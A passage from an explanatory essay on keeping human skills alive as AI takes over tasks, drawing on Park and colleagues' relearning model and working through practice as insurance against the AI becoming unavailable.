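
Timing can also limit the drawbacks. Park and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator recommends more manual flying when pilots' workload is low.

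Preserving some expertise is probably cheaper than keeping everyone in practice. In Park and colleagues' model, raising the baseline ability to relearn, ε, from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the time to reach half skill from 78 units to 28. They recommend preserving training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to maintain this ability. Documents alone may not be enough if a skill is hard to put into words, which is a reason to keep some practising experts too.

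If nobody is willing to give up AI, a plan that relies on withdrawal is useless under either explanation. Regular practice and a reserve of experts would still help, but they would have to continue for as long as people use the AI.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Protecting every old skill would be wasteful. Few people regret that engineers no longer use slide rules, and practicing an obsolete skill takes time away from learning something more useful.

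Park and colleagues test this objection with a model of two skills that share a person's time. When AI takes over one skill and the person puts all the freed time into the other, average skill rises slightly. When AI becomes good at both skills, the person gets worse at both. They treat this decline as a reason to worry, but losing both skills does harm only if people would need them again or valued the work for its own sake.

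One way to decide whether to keep practising a skill is to treat practice as insurance. Suppose practice costs 4 per cent of output and fully preserves the skill, and each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that the AI becomes unavailable or untrustworthy. If that happens, people who lost the skill produce less than people who kept it, and the gap equals half of normal output until they relearn it. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the protection is worth 2.2 per cent of a year's output if relearning takes 10 years, which is less than practice costs, but 4.9 per cent if it takes 30 years and 8.3 per cent if people never relearn.

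On these numbers, practice is worth its cost if relearning the skill would take 30 years, but not if it would take 10. The employer needs a rough estimate of the relearning time, but doesn't need to know whether a loss that lasts 30 years would ever end.
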